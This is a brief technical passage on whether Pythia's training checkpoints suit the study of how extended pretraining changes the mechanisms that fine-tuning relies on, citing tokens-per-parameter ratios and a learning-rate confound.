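Pythia's checkpoints could be used to study how longer pretraining changes the mechanisms that fine-tuning uses, and researchers have already traced its circuits through both pretraining and fine-tuning. But the 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained on only about 210 tokens per parameter, probably too few for long pretraining to have done much harm. The 160-million-parameter model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, but it can only do simple tasks. In both models, the learning rate also fell as the token count rose, so later checkpoints differ from earlier ones in more than the number of tokens.
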